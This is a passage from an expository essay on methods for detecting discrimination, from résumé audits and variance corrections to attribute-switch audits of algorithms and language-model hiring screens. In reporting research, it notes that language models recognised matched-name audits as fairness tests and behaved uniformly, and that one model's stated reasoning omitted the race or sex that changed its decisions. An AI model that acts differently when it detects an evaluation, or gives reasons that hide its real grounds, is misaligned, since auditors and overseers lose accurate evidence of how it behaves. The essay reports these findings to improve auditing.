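Heckman and Siegelman had another objection, which applies even if the names are perfect. Even if employers believe that qualities a résumé does not show, such as reliability, are equally good *on average* in both groups, they may believe that these qualities vary more in one group. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, complained that other researchers had ignored this objection for almost twenty years.

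Suppose an employer adds up an applicant's résumé score and unseen qualities, and calls back anyone whose total exceeds 10. The unseen qualities average zero for everybody. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2 points among white applicants and 1 point among Black applicants. If the qualities follow a normal distribution, the chance of a callback is

P(callback) = Φ((x − d − 10) / σ)

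where x is the résumé score, σ is the standard deviation, d is the number of points the employer deducts because of race (always zero for white applicants), and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

| Résumé score | Deduction for Black applicants | White callbacks | Black callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 16% | 2% |
| 12 | 0 | 84% | 98% |
| 12 | 1 | 84% | 84% |

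An applicant with a score of 8 needs unusually good unseen qualities to pass. More white applicants have them, so the tester finds a large gap even though the employer deducts nothing. An applicant with a score of 12 is rejected only if those qualities are unusually bad. This is also true of more white applicants, so the gap reverses. In the last row, the employer deducts a point from every Black applicant, but the difference in spread completely hides the deduction.

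An employer reading a written application can't see the applicant's other qualities. Neumark points out that if every employer knew only the résumé and how widely those qualities vary in each group, they would all make the same choice. The model therefore needs another source of randomness, such as employers making different guesses about the missing qualities.

Neumark's correction uses résumés of more than one quality. If the employer who deducts a point receives résumés scoring 8 and 12, the higher score raises white callbacks from 16 to 84 per cent and Black callbacks from 0.1 to 84 per cent. In standard deviations from the bar, white applicants move from −1 to 1 and Black applicants from −3 to 1. The same four points move Black applicants twice as far, so the spread of their unseen qualities must be half as large as that of white applicants. These results imply that white applicants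 have an even chance of a callback at 10 points and Black applicants at 11, and the one-point difference is the hidden deduction.

Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the quality of their résumés, so Neumark could apply the method to their data. A better résumé raised white callbacks from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent but Black callbacks only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent. In Neumark's model, this means that unseen qualities vary more among Black applicants, the reverse of the example above. If the résumés were fairly weak, this greater variation would have helped Black applicants, and the raw gap would understate the discrimination against them. The corrected effect was between 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points, depending on the sample and the controls, compared with 3 before correction. But the margins of error were wide, and the difference in variation between the two groups was not statistically significant.

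The method assumes that employers value a given credential equally in both groups, which is a strong assumption about people suspected of discriminating. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that good résumés did so little for Black applicants because some employers stop reading when they see the name. If so, the weak response to credentials is itself discrimination, not a result of spread. Neumark can partly check the assumption, because a difference in spread should shrink the effect of every credential by the same proportion. The data were consistent with that, but employers who discounted all of a Black applicant's credentials by the same proportion would produce the same pattern.

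In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to the ten studies they could find with suitable data. All ten had originally reported discrimination. The four housing studies still showed discrimination after the correction. In the six job studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

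The correction had different effects across studies and groups. In a Belgian study of applicants with Turkish names, it turned an 8-point gap against them into a 4-point gap in their favour, so the evidence of discrimination disappeared. For Pakistani applicants in Canada, the estimate barely changed, from 7.3 points to 7.6, but the correction made it too imprecise to remain significant. In the same study, the estimated discrimination against Chinese and Indian applicants grew. The estimate for Middle Eastern applicants in a Swedish study was almost unchanged.

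The correction removes different treatment that results from different spreads. Neumark argues that legal writers have not regarded such treatment as discrimination, and that it is largely an artefact of sending employers a narrow range of résumés. The second point is a good one, because a gap at one score may not exist at another, as with the tenure bar, and a study that uses only one kind of résumé can't show whether it does.

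The legal point is less convincing. Neumark and Rich quote a federal rule that employers must not judge individuals by characteristics "generally attributed to the group". It would be odd for that rule to prohibit assumptions about a group's average but allow assumptions about its spread. In the first row of the table, a Black applicant and a white applicant sent the same résumé, and the white applicant was seven times as likely to get a call. If the employer used race to guess at their unseen qualities, the uncorrected gap correctly shows that race affected the decision, even though the employer applied no penalty for race itself.

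## Switching the attribute in an algorithm's input

Suppose the university replaces its tenure committee with a computer program that reads two entries in each candidate's file, the number of papers and the sex. Nobody could repeat the committee's meeting with Clara as a man, but anyone with access to the program can run her file twice, change only the entry for sex, and compare the answers. If f is the program, x her record and a her sex, the auditor checks whether

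f(x, a) = f(x, a′)

where a′ is the other sex. The auditor then does the same for every candidate and counts the decisions that change.

An auditor can make the ideal comparison with a program by setting every input, so that only the entry for sex differs between two runs. By contrast, a résumé study has to assign names at random because two applications may differ in ways the researcher has overlooked. If the program always gives the same answer to the same input, the difference between the two outputs is exactly the controlled direct effect of the sex entry for that record. The auditor can also invent candidates with every number of papers from 0 to 30, which would expose a double standard that doesn't show up at Clara's 12 papers.

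### Counting the decisions that change

Joshi (2025) tried this in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, using models that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Joshi trained four standard kinds of statistical model on data from the US National Institute of Justice and used each one to predict the outcome for people outside its training data. Joshi then switched everyone's recorded race between Black and white and predicted again. The results cover 25,750 people, according to the paper's tables (its text gives 250,000). In the table below, "better" means the prediction changed from reoffending to not reoffending, and "worse" means the reverse.

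| Model | Black people, better if listed as white | Black people, worse if listed as white | White people, better if listed as Black | White people, worse if listed as Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 27 | 14 | 13 | 15 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0 | 354 | 265 | 0 |
| Random forest | 208 | 184 | 136 | 153 |
| Gradient boosting | 84 | 355 | 230 | 48 |

Joshi analysed these counts with *McNemar's test*, which ignores everyone whose prediction stayed the same and asks whether the changes go in one direction more often than chance would explain. If b predictions changed one way and c the other, the usual formula is

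(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If each change were equally likely to go either way, the result would exceed 3.84 less than 5 per cent of the time. For Black people, it is 166 under gradient boosting and 1.3 under the random forest. Joshi used a version of the test that works better with small numbers and found a significant imbalance only for linear discriminant analysis and gradient boosting.

But switching race changed 681 of the random forest's predictions, more than the 619 it changed under linear discriminant analysis. The random forest shows no significant imbalance only because these changes nearly cancel out. So although McNemar's test is a good way to find out whether a model systematically favours one race, it can miss the effect of race on individual decisions. The random forest would have given 208 Black people a better prediction if their files had listed them as white. Each of them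 seems to have a complaint of direct discrimination, and the fact that 184 other Black people benefited from being listed as Black does not answer it.

Reporting the two directions separately is useful. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a positive switch rate, the share of unfavourable decisions that become favourable, and a negative switch rate, the share of favourable decisions that become unfavourable. (It calculates them after adjusting other features too, but they work equally well when only the attribute is switched.) For Black people under the random forest, the positive rate is 2 per cent and the negative rate is 4 per cent.

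The two models with a clear imbalance favoured Black people over white people with the same record, yet both predicted good outcomes for Black people less often overall, by nearly 5 percentage points. Differences in the rest of the record, which includes prior arrests, must therefore more than account for that gap, and switching race alone does not show whether that is fair. Joshi calls these models not discriminatory, but perhaps guilty of "reverse discrimination". The comparison gives no reason for that distinction. In *Carson*, the court asked the same question about a white employee that it would have asked about a Black one.

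### Models that never receive the attribute

A program that has no entry for sex always passes this test, because there is nothing to switch. That is the right result for the university that really counts only papers, at least if the question is whether it held Clara's sex against her. But a program with no entry for sex would also pass if it rejected anyone who had ever taken maternity leave, even though that rule could never exclude a man.

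In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) discuss *fairness through unawareness*, the idea that an algorithm is fair so long as it doesn't use the protected attribute. They object that other features can carry the same information. They imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of one race also prefer red cars, so the insurer charges them more without knowing their race, even though they drive no more aggressively than anyone else.

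Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, measured this in a small artificial hiring program. The program reads only an applicant's years of experience and college rank (lower is better), so switching ethnicity alone would change none of its decisions. In the simulated population, however, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to the college rank. An applicant with 12 years of experience gets the job if their college is ranked 16, but not if it is ranked 21. When Akash and colleagues switched ethnicity and adjusted the college rank to match, 2,250 of 30,000 decisions changed.

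An auditor can partly close the gap by switching the substitutes as well. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, divides a job applicant's features into two groups: qualifications, and protected attributes with their close substitutes. The method holds the qualifications fixed, resets the second group to the values of an advantaged applicant, and scores the applicant again. Barach tested it on census records, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for advancing to the next round. On average, the second group of features added 7.5 points to the scores of advantaged people and subtracted 8.0 points from the scores of disadvantaged people.

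Barach also reports that a reviewer who looked at the 5 per cent of decisions with the most suspicious scores would find 55 per cent of the people the program had harmed, compared with 6 per cent if the reviewer chose cases by group membership. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Barach's definition of harm uses the same reset, counting people as harmed if it would change their rejection to an acceptance. More usefully, Barach finds that the share of a score that comes from protected features is worse than chance at identifying the decisions those features changed. A large share need not change the decision, since someone far below the cutoff will be rejected however the program uses their race.

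The method can only reset the substitutes that somebody has thought to list, and any others escape it. Someone also has to decide what counts as a qualification. (Whether the law treats a close substitute like the attribute itself is a separate question.)

### Applicants who hardly exist

Another objection is that switching one entry can produce an unrealistic person. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, consider a lender's program that uses race and postcode. In a segregated city, a white applicant may live where almost nobody is Black. If the auditor changes the applicant's race but keeps the postcode, the result is someone who, in their words, "may not exist statistically". The program was trained on few such people or none, so its answer may be poor evidence of how it treats ordinary Black applicants. Some combinations are also contradictory. Akash and colleagues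 point out that an auditor who changes "male" to "female" must also change "husband" to "wife".

Popoola and Sheppard instead compare each applicant with a real applicant from the other group who has similar finances and the same repayment result. This guarantees that the comparator exists, but two real people differ in many ways, so the method gives up the main advantage of testing a program, which is being able to change only the protected attribute. They acknowledge that their matches do not show what would have happened to the same person had that person belonged to the other group.

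Matching can also pair people who aren't very similar. Joshi paired each person with the most similar person of the other race and concluded that all four models were biased against Black people. Under linear discriminant analysis, 48 per cent of the Black people got a different prediction from their match, about the same as if people had been paired at random. The matches therefore can't have been close, and the matching result deserves much less weight than the result from switching race.

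Popoola and Sheppard raise a further problem that neither kind of comparison reveals if the auditor looks only at decisions. A lender might approve one applicant mainly because of her credit score and income, and a similar applicant from another group mainly because of his job history and collateral. Both get the loan, but the lender has judged them by different standards. Popoola and Sheppard test for this by measuring how much each feature contributed to each applicant's score.

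### Swapping names in text

Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, take ordinary text as input. A résumé has no entry for race, so the auditor changes a sign of it, usually the name. To test for sex discrimination, the auditor can change "he" to "she". This repeats the résumé study with a model in place of the employer. It has the same weakness, that a name may suggest class as well as race, but the auditor can give the same model the same résumé under both names, as often as necessary.

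Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models from eight developers this way. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, identical within each pair except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model then had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for all 24,024 pairs.

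GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, chose white names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names, about the same gap that Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. Every model from 2024 or later either had no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku by 5.80 points.

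Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' efforts to make models better behaved caused it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of their models dates from before 2024. As with the random forest, the averages also hide differences within individual pairs. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, so changing the name changed the outcome about 15 per cent of the time, five times as often as the average gap might suggest.

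The surrounding text can matter more than the choice of model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and asked them to screen résumés that differed in the applicant's apparent race or sex. With little other information in the request, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less. Adding Meta's name, location and published description of its culture raised the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points, and the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 6 to 9. The gaps went as high as 12 points when averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate, and reached 15 with particular versions. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

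Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the instructions limited acceptances to the top 10 per cent of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers switched the candidate's race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. An auditor therefore can't rely on the model's stated reasons in place of switching the attribute.

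### When the test looks like a test

A more recent audit, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found almost no difference between groups. It sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and a version of Qwen3.5. The applications differed only in the name. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher than white ones, but this difference was too small to be significant after the correction. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any group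 difference in the rankings.

This does not contradict Karvonen and Marks, who also found little bias in short requests. Vohra and Ravikiran kept their instructions short and left out the kind of company detail that had produced the large gaps.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found a problem with the method. When the four applications were identical apart from names that suggested different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the researchers asked afterwards what such requests were for, 89 per cent of the models' answers described them as tests of fairness or bias. That figure fell to 2 per cent when the researchers gave the four candidates different qualifications and balanced these across races over many requests. Exact matching makes the switch informative, but placing the matched applications side by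 side makes the test easy to recognise. Showing the model one application at a time, or disguising the comparison, is safer.

### What else in a text carries race or sex

A name is only one way to indicate a person's race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways in 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. The requests gave the user's first name, stated the user's race and sex outright, included a real person's earlier conversations from that demographic group, or put the question in African American English. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

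Three models and three kinds of advice made nine cases. In eight of them, at least one cue suggested that the model favoured Black users while another suggested that it favoured white users. Cues for sex also conflicted in eight of the nine cases. An auditor who used a single cue would have got the direction of the racial gap wrong about a third of the time, judged against the majority of cues.

One reason is that the models often failed to infer the user's race from the cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it recognised a Black user 99 per cent of the time from an outright statement, between 9 and 36 per cent of the time from a name (depending on the list of names), and less than 2 per cent of the time from earlier conversations. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped the names Maurice and Jerome from their study because people, too, often failed to infer race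 from them. If a model doesn't connect a name with a race, finding no gap between names is weak evidence of how it would treat someone whose race it had identified.

The cues also change other things. A different dialect has different grammar and words, and an earlier conversation brings in new topics. OLMo 2 never guessed from the dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers changed the most of the three models when the dialect changed. It seems to have reacted to the language itself rather than to race, which still puts speakers of the dialect at risk of different treatment.

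For the same reason, removing the name does not hide the applicant's race or sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine downloadable models in which the prose of anonymised résumés still revealed applicants' identities. Karvonen and Marks removed identifying details from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni group. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. A college can indicate things other than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed a pattern in the models' internal activity that they had linked to race using different texts. This is fairly good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college.

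The result also depends on what the auditor asks the model for. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as better qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under different names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the words of praise or criticism varied slightly with the name, mainly in the most extreme summaries. A count of yes and no answers would miss this variation, which might influence an employer who reads only the summaries.

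### Why this is not counterfactual fairness

Researchers often mistakenly call the switch a test of *counterfactual fairness*. Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness lets everything the attribute influences change with it. But *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of the field by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), explains the concept with a loan decision that should not depend on race or gender "provided all other attributes remain constant". *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise defines it using pairs of inputs that differ only in the attribute.

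Kusner and colleagues hold constant only things "which are not causally dependent on A". Their formula includes the person's actual features, X = x, as evidence about the person's background factors, just as Clara's 12 papers were used in the abduction step. A reader might mistake this for an instruction to keep those features fixed. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) correct this mistake in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, where they point out that gender affects income, so an auditor who wants the counterfactual can't change the gender and leave the income alone.

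Other researchers distinguish the two ideas. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) call the plain switch a "flip" and use it as a baseline. They note that it leaves features that depend on the attribute unchanged. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) cites Kusner and colleagues but uses a different name, counterfactual invariance, for its own requirement that a model behave the same way when only the demographic wording changes.

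The distinction matters because a program can pass one test and fail the other. A program that counts only papers passes the switch test, but in the toy model it is not counterfactually fair to Clara, who would have had 18 papers and tenure as a man. The reverse can happen in the red car example. Kusner and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear version, an insurer that uses both race and colour can subtract the part of a driver's taste for red that comes from race and charge only for aggressive driving. That insurer is counterfactually fair but fails the switch test. If the auditor changes a driver's race and leaves the car red, the insurer's estimate of how aggressively that person drives will change, and so will the price.

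## When the attribute has shaped the features held fixed

Switch tests and résumé studies hold a record fixed, but the protected attribute may have helped shape that record, as sex does in the tenure example. Running the toy model on a whole population of candidates, rather than on Clara alone, shows how much this matters.

### Two tenure rules

The equation for publications is now

X = 18 − 6A + U

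A and U mean what they did before, except that U is now centered on zero. At U = 0, a man writes 18 papers and a woman writes 12. (The equation treats the record as an effect of sex, but Mossé and colleagues discuss the objection that such features may be part of the attribute itself.) Suppose that U takes each whole number from −10 to 10 equally often among both sexes. Women then have between 2 and 22 papers, and men between 8 and 28.

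The university might follow either of two rules. The *equal rule* gives tenure to anyone with at least 15 papers, while the *double standard* requires at least 15 papers from men and 17 from women.

| | Men who get tenure | Women who get tenure | Records at which a man succeeds and a woman fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 67% | 38% | None |
| Double standard | 67% | 29% | 15 and 16 papers |

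A tester who compares women and men with the same number of papers finds no difference in tenure decisions under the equal rule, even though far more men than women get tenure. Under the double standard, the tester finds a difference only at 15 and 16 papers.

But a woman's U is always six higher than that of a man with the same record. At 12 papers, a woman has a U of 0 and a man has a U of −6. If U is merit, the tester has matched an average woman with a man who is weaker than about three-quarters of men.

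That assumption is doubtful, because U also includes luck, health and a well-funded laboratory. If U is mostly luck, people with equal records differ mostly in luck, and the woman's complaint is much weaker. The university might also say that it rewards the research people have done, not what they could have done in better circumstances.

In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) raise the same concern about a bank that judges applicants by salary and account balance, both of which gender may affect.

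### When controlling for a consequence misleads

Researchers *control* for a feature when they hold it fixed. If they want the total effect of sex on tenure, controlling for papers is a mistake. Under the equal rule, it reduces a gap of 29 percentage points to zero.

Controlling for papers can also mislead someone who only wants the direct effect. Suppose candidates give a talk as well, and the talk reveals their U. The committee scores each candidate as

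score = X + U/2 − 3A

so it deducts three points from every woman. Now compare a woman and a man with 12 papers each. Her U is 0, so she scores 12 + 0 − 3 = 9. His U is −6, so he scores 12 − 3 = 9. They tie, and so do women and men at every other record they share, because the woman's better talk exactly makes up for the deduction. A researcher who has only the publication counts would conclude that this committee treats the sexes alike. If the deduction were two points, the researcher would find a bias in favour of women.

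Women and men have the same average U in the whole population and differ only when the researcher compares people with equal records. This difference doesn't distort the comparison if the committee learns about U only through papers, but it does if the committee also learns about U from something the researcher hasn't recorded, such as the quality of a talk. Recording the quality of the talk and holding it fixed too would reveal the deduction. Résumé studies avoid the problem by assigning names at random.

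So a researcher is right to control for a consequence of sex when the question is only how the committee decides, and when the researcher also holds fixed anything else that influenced the committee and differs between women and men with equal records. If the committee sees only a publication count, comparing candidates with equal records gives the correct verdict on both rules. Their hidden merit is irrelevant because the committee can't react to what it doesn't know.

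### Records that start with a biased decision

Researchers sometimes control for a consequence of race without choosing to. Police records describe people officers stopped, court records describe people prosecutors charged, and personnel files describe people someone hired. If race influenced that earlier decision, being in the data is partly a consequence of race.

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) gives the example of officers who stop white people only for serious crimes such as assault, but stop other people whatever they are doing. In an invented case, officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people, and 100 in each group are committing an assault. The officers stop all 200, plus 300 of the other Black people for trivial reasons.

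| | Stops | Uses of force |
|---|---|---|
| Black people, assault | 100 | 50 |
| Black people, trivial reason | 300 | 30 |
| White people, assault | 100 | 40 |

Officers used force against twice as many Black people as white people, although the two groups behaved identically. Yet the officers look biased against white people in the records, because they used force in 40 per cent of recorded stops of white people and 20 per cent of those of Black people.

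A researcher who knew the reason for each stop could at least compare the assaults, 50 against 40. Knox and colleagues reply that records leave out things like an officer's suspicion or sense of threat, which affect both the stop and the use of force. Even perfect information about each stop would leave another problem. If the 30 Black people who suffered force after a trivial stop had been white, officers would not have stopped them, and so would not have used force. Comparing them with white people whom officers *did* stop misses this.

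Knox and colleagues work out the size of the error. Let ρ (rho) be the share of stopped Black people whom officers would have left alone if they had been white. In the simplest case, the average effect of race on the stopped Black people is

(Black force rate − white force rate) + ρ × white force rate

In the example, ρ is 300/400, or 0.75, so the effect is (0.20 − 0.40) + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.10. Counting people gives the same answer. Officers used force against 80 of the 400 people and would have used it against 40 if all 400 had been white, a difference of 40 out of 400, or 0.10.

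Knox and colleagues applied this approach to about five million pedestrian stops in New York between 2003 and 2013. An analysis that assumed no bias in the stops implied that police had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race. The corrected estimate was 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people that were discriminatory from 10 to 39 per cent.

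These numbers depend heavily on ρ, and we can learn almost nothing about it from police records. Knox and colleagues took a value of about a third from earlier research. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) reported in *Corrigendum* that a coding error had made them use 0.35 for Black people instead of 0.32. Fixing this changed some estimates slightly and none of the conclusions. They also assume that officers never stop a white person when they would ignore a Black or Hispanic person in the same circumstances, and that the recorded circumstances capture every relevant difference between the encounters of each group. Neither assumption can be exactly true, so the direction of the correction is more certain than its size. A count of all the people officers see, perhaps from traffic cameras, would be better than a value of ρ from earlier research.

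Evidence from two other cities, Chicago and Seattle, supports the same conclusion. In *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) estimated who was at risk of arrest, using large differences in how readily officers make arrests. Black people were 56 per cent of those arrested but only about 49 per cent of those at risk. Correcting for this difference doubled the measured racial disparity in force.

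### Studying a later decision by itself

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) argues that earlier bias does not always prevent researchers from using court records to study discrimination by prosecutors. A police officer sees a suspect, makes an arrest and writes a report. A prosecutor then reads the report and decides whether to bring charges. The race the officer saw may have influenced the arrest, but the arrest happens before the prosecutor learns the suspect's race. An experimenter could in principle change "Black" to "white" in the report after the arrest but before the prosecutor reads it.

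The result of that experiment is the quantity Gaebler and colleagues want to estimate:

E[Y(Black) − Y(white) | arrested]

Here Y(Black) is 1 if the prosecutor would charge the person when the report describes a Black suspect, and 0 otherwise. Y(white) is defined the same way for a white suspect, and E is the average over everyone the police arrested. The officer may have been biased to any degree.

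Estimating this from ordinary records requires a condition called *subset ignorability*. Among arrested people whose files look the same to the researcher, the race in the report must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would respond to either description. The condition fails if, for example, prosecutors also read witness statements that the researcher never sees, and such statements are more common in cases with white suspects. The unrecorded talk in the tenure example creates the same problem.

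The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Knox and colleagues mainly want the combined effect of race on being stopped and then suffering force, which researchers underestimate if they leave out the stop. They also consider the narrower effect on force alone, but think researchers can't estimate it from police records, because the suspicion that leads an officer to stop someone also makes force more likely. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that their approach might sometimes work with a single officer, who glimpses a driver's skin and later reads an unexpected name on the licence. But this doesn't address unrecorded suspicion. Their case is much stronger for a prosecutor who works from a written file that the researcher can also read.

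Even then, the result applies only to the prosecutor. If officers describe Black suspects in harsher terms, a prosecutor who treats equal reports equally will charge more Black people, and this test will find no discrimination in the charging.

Lending data have a similar gap. Popoola and Sheppard, who match loan applicants partly on whether they repaid, acknowledge that lenders observe repayment only for the people they approved.

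### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) define terms that cover both the slanted report and the fair prosecutor. They choose one decision to study and specify which earlier decisions to include. *Direct* discrimination is different treatment of people who look the same to the person making the decision under study. *Total* discrimination is the difference in treatment between people who were equally qualified before any of the included decisions. *Systemic* discrimination is the part of the total that comes from discrimination in the earlier decisions, and it would remain even if the person making the decision under study used the same rule for everyone.

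In one example, three imaginary economists study whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally to Black and white patients. A nurse takes each patient's history before the doctor sees them.

- One economist gives Black and white patients identical nurse's notes, and finds that doctors recommend screening slightly *less* often to white patients.
- Another gives the patients identical histories to tell the nurse, and finds that doctors recommend it slightly more often to white patients. The nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious language, and the doctors only partly allow for this.
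- The last compares patients who have the same true cancer status, and finds that white patients are much more likely to get a recommendation. Black patients less often know their family's medical history, because their parents and grandparents saw doctors less.

All three are right, because each defines equally qualified patients differently. Economists have long warned against "bad controls", meaning features that discrimination has affected. In the example, the nurse's notes are a good control when studying the doctor but a bad one when studying the clinic.

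We can divide the tenure model in the same way. Suppose the six missing papers result from discrimination elsewhere in the university, such as heavier teaching loads for women. Under the double standard, 8 of every 21 women fail although a man with the same U succeeds. If we first remove the higher bar for women, two of the eight get tenure, so their cases are direct. Restoring the six papers then gets tenure for the other six women, so their cases are systemic.

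The division is less clear for an individual. A woman with U = 3 has 15 papers, and would get tenure if the university dropped the higher bar. She would also get it under the higher bar if she had the six missing papers. Whether her case is direct or systemic depends on whether we change the bar or the number of papers first. Bohren and colleagues recognise that the order can matter, and one of their formulas averages over the two orders.

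If the six papers are missing because of women's choices about family life, it is less obvious that their absence reflects discrimination. Bohren and colleagues call this an open debate, and a researcher has to decide whether to include those choices.

### Two experiments on accumulated discrimination

To measure systemic discrimination, Bohren and colleagues extended the résumé study into what they call an *iterated audit*, which also tests how an earlier decision affects a later one. They sent applications to car companies, the sector where Kline and colleagues had found the largest racial gap. Some of the fictitious applicants had no experience, and others had held one similar job.

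| Experience | Callbacks, white names | Callbacks, Black names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% |

An ordinary résumé study of experienced applicants would find a gap of only 4 points. But Black applicants are less likely to get the first job that would make them experienced. To estimate how much less likely, Bohren and colleagues surveyed 107 hiring managers and counted local job openings. The managers said that about 55 per cent of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer, and the median number of openings was eight.

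A rough calculation shows why the number of openings matters. If every application has an independent chance of success, an inexperienced applicant who applies for one job has a 14 per cent chance of an offer with a white name and a 7 per cent chance with a Black name. The chances of at least one offer are 70 and 45 per cent with eight applications, and 99 and 90 per cent with 30. The difference in experience between the two groups is therefore greatest when there are some jobs but not many. Bohren and colleagues found that, at the median number of openings, direct discrimination made up only about half of total discrimination.

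The study was small, with 1,001 observations, and the difference between the two racial gaps fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The estimate of total discrimination also relies on what managers said they would do. The mechanism is plausible, but "about half" is a rough figure. (It comes from the 2024 draft. Bohren and colleagues published the paper in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.)

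Their other experiment concerned letters of recommendation for jobs in science and engineering. They gave a large language model identical résumés with men's or women's names and had it write the letters. Its letters for men put more emphasis on independence and leadership, much as human referees' letters do in earlier studies. The researchers then showed 296 hiring managers three kinds of application:

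- a man's name with a letter written for a man
- a woman's name with that same letter, changing only the name and pronouns
- a woman's name with a letter written for a woman

When the letters were the same, managers rated men and women about equally. Women with letters written for women did worse than men with letters written for men, by 0.29 standard deviations on the likelihood of being hired and 0.31 on pay. Almost all of this gap came from the letters. A test that held the letter fixed would correctly show that the managers did not discriminate, but it would not detect the disadvantage women faced because of their letters.

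The researchers also tried the more common method of measuring the language in each letter, such as words about ability or leadership, and controlling for it. The gap barely changed. Someone relying on that method might have concluded that the letters didn't matter and blamed the gap on the managers. Because a language model wrote the letters, the experiment is better evidence that such differences *can* affect hiring than of how much they do in practice.

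### When few people share a record

To compare equal records in real data, a tester needs people from both groups who have those records. Statisticians call this *overlap*. In the tenure population, 6 of every 21 women have fewer than 8 papers and no man does, so there are no real men to compare those women with. At 22 papers, the tester compares the most productive women with men who are only somewhat above average.

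Now suppose people vary less, and U runs only from −3 to 3. Women have 9 to 15 papers and men have 15 to 21. The only record they share is 15, which belongs to the best women and the weakest men. At 15 papers the men get tenure and the women do not, so the double standard is still visible. But the finding depends on one-seventh of each group, and anything unusual about those people could distort it.

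If U runs from −2 to 2, women have 10 to 14 papers, men have 16 to 20, and no woman has the same record as a man. The university gives tenure to every man and no woman, as it would under the equal rule, the double standard, or a rule that excluded women altogether. No amount of data about these candidates could distinguish these rules. A statistical model might still produce an estimate of the effect of sex at equal records, but the estimate would come from the model's assumptions about records that nobody has.

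Gaebler and colleagues recommend restricting the analysis to the range where the groups overlap. Popoola and Sheppard's matching method can similarly leave an applicant unmatched if the nearest person in the other group is too different. Excluding people is better than matching them badly, but the result then applies only to people who resemble someone in the other group. In the tenure model, this excludes the women with the fewest papers, who may include those whom motherhood affected most.

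Experimenters and auditors can invent the missing applicants, but someone with only past records can't. In the policing example, every person the officers stopped for a trivial reason was Black, so the records contain no white person to compare with any of those 300.

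## The objection that race or sex cannot be changed alone

Missing applicants and misleading controls make the standard comparison hard to carry out. Some critics think it would be impossible even with perfect data, because "change her sex and nothing else" does not describe a possible change. People often conflate three worries: that nobody can in practice change a person's race or sex, that the changed person would be somebody else, and that race and sex may be inseparable from the features the tester holds fixed.

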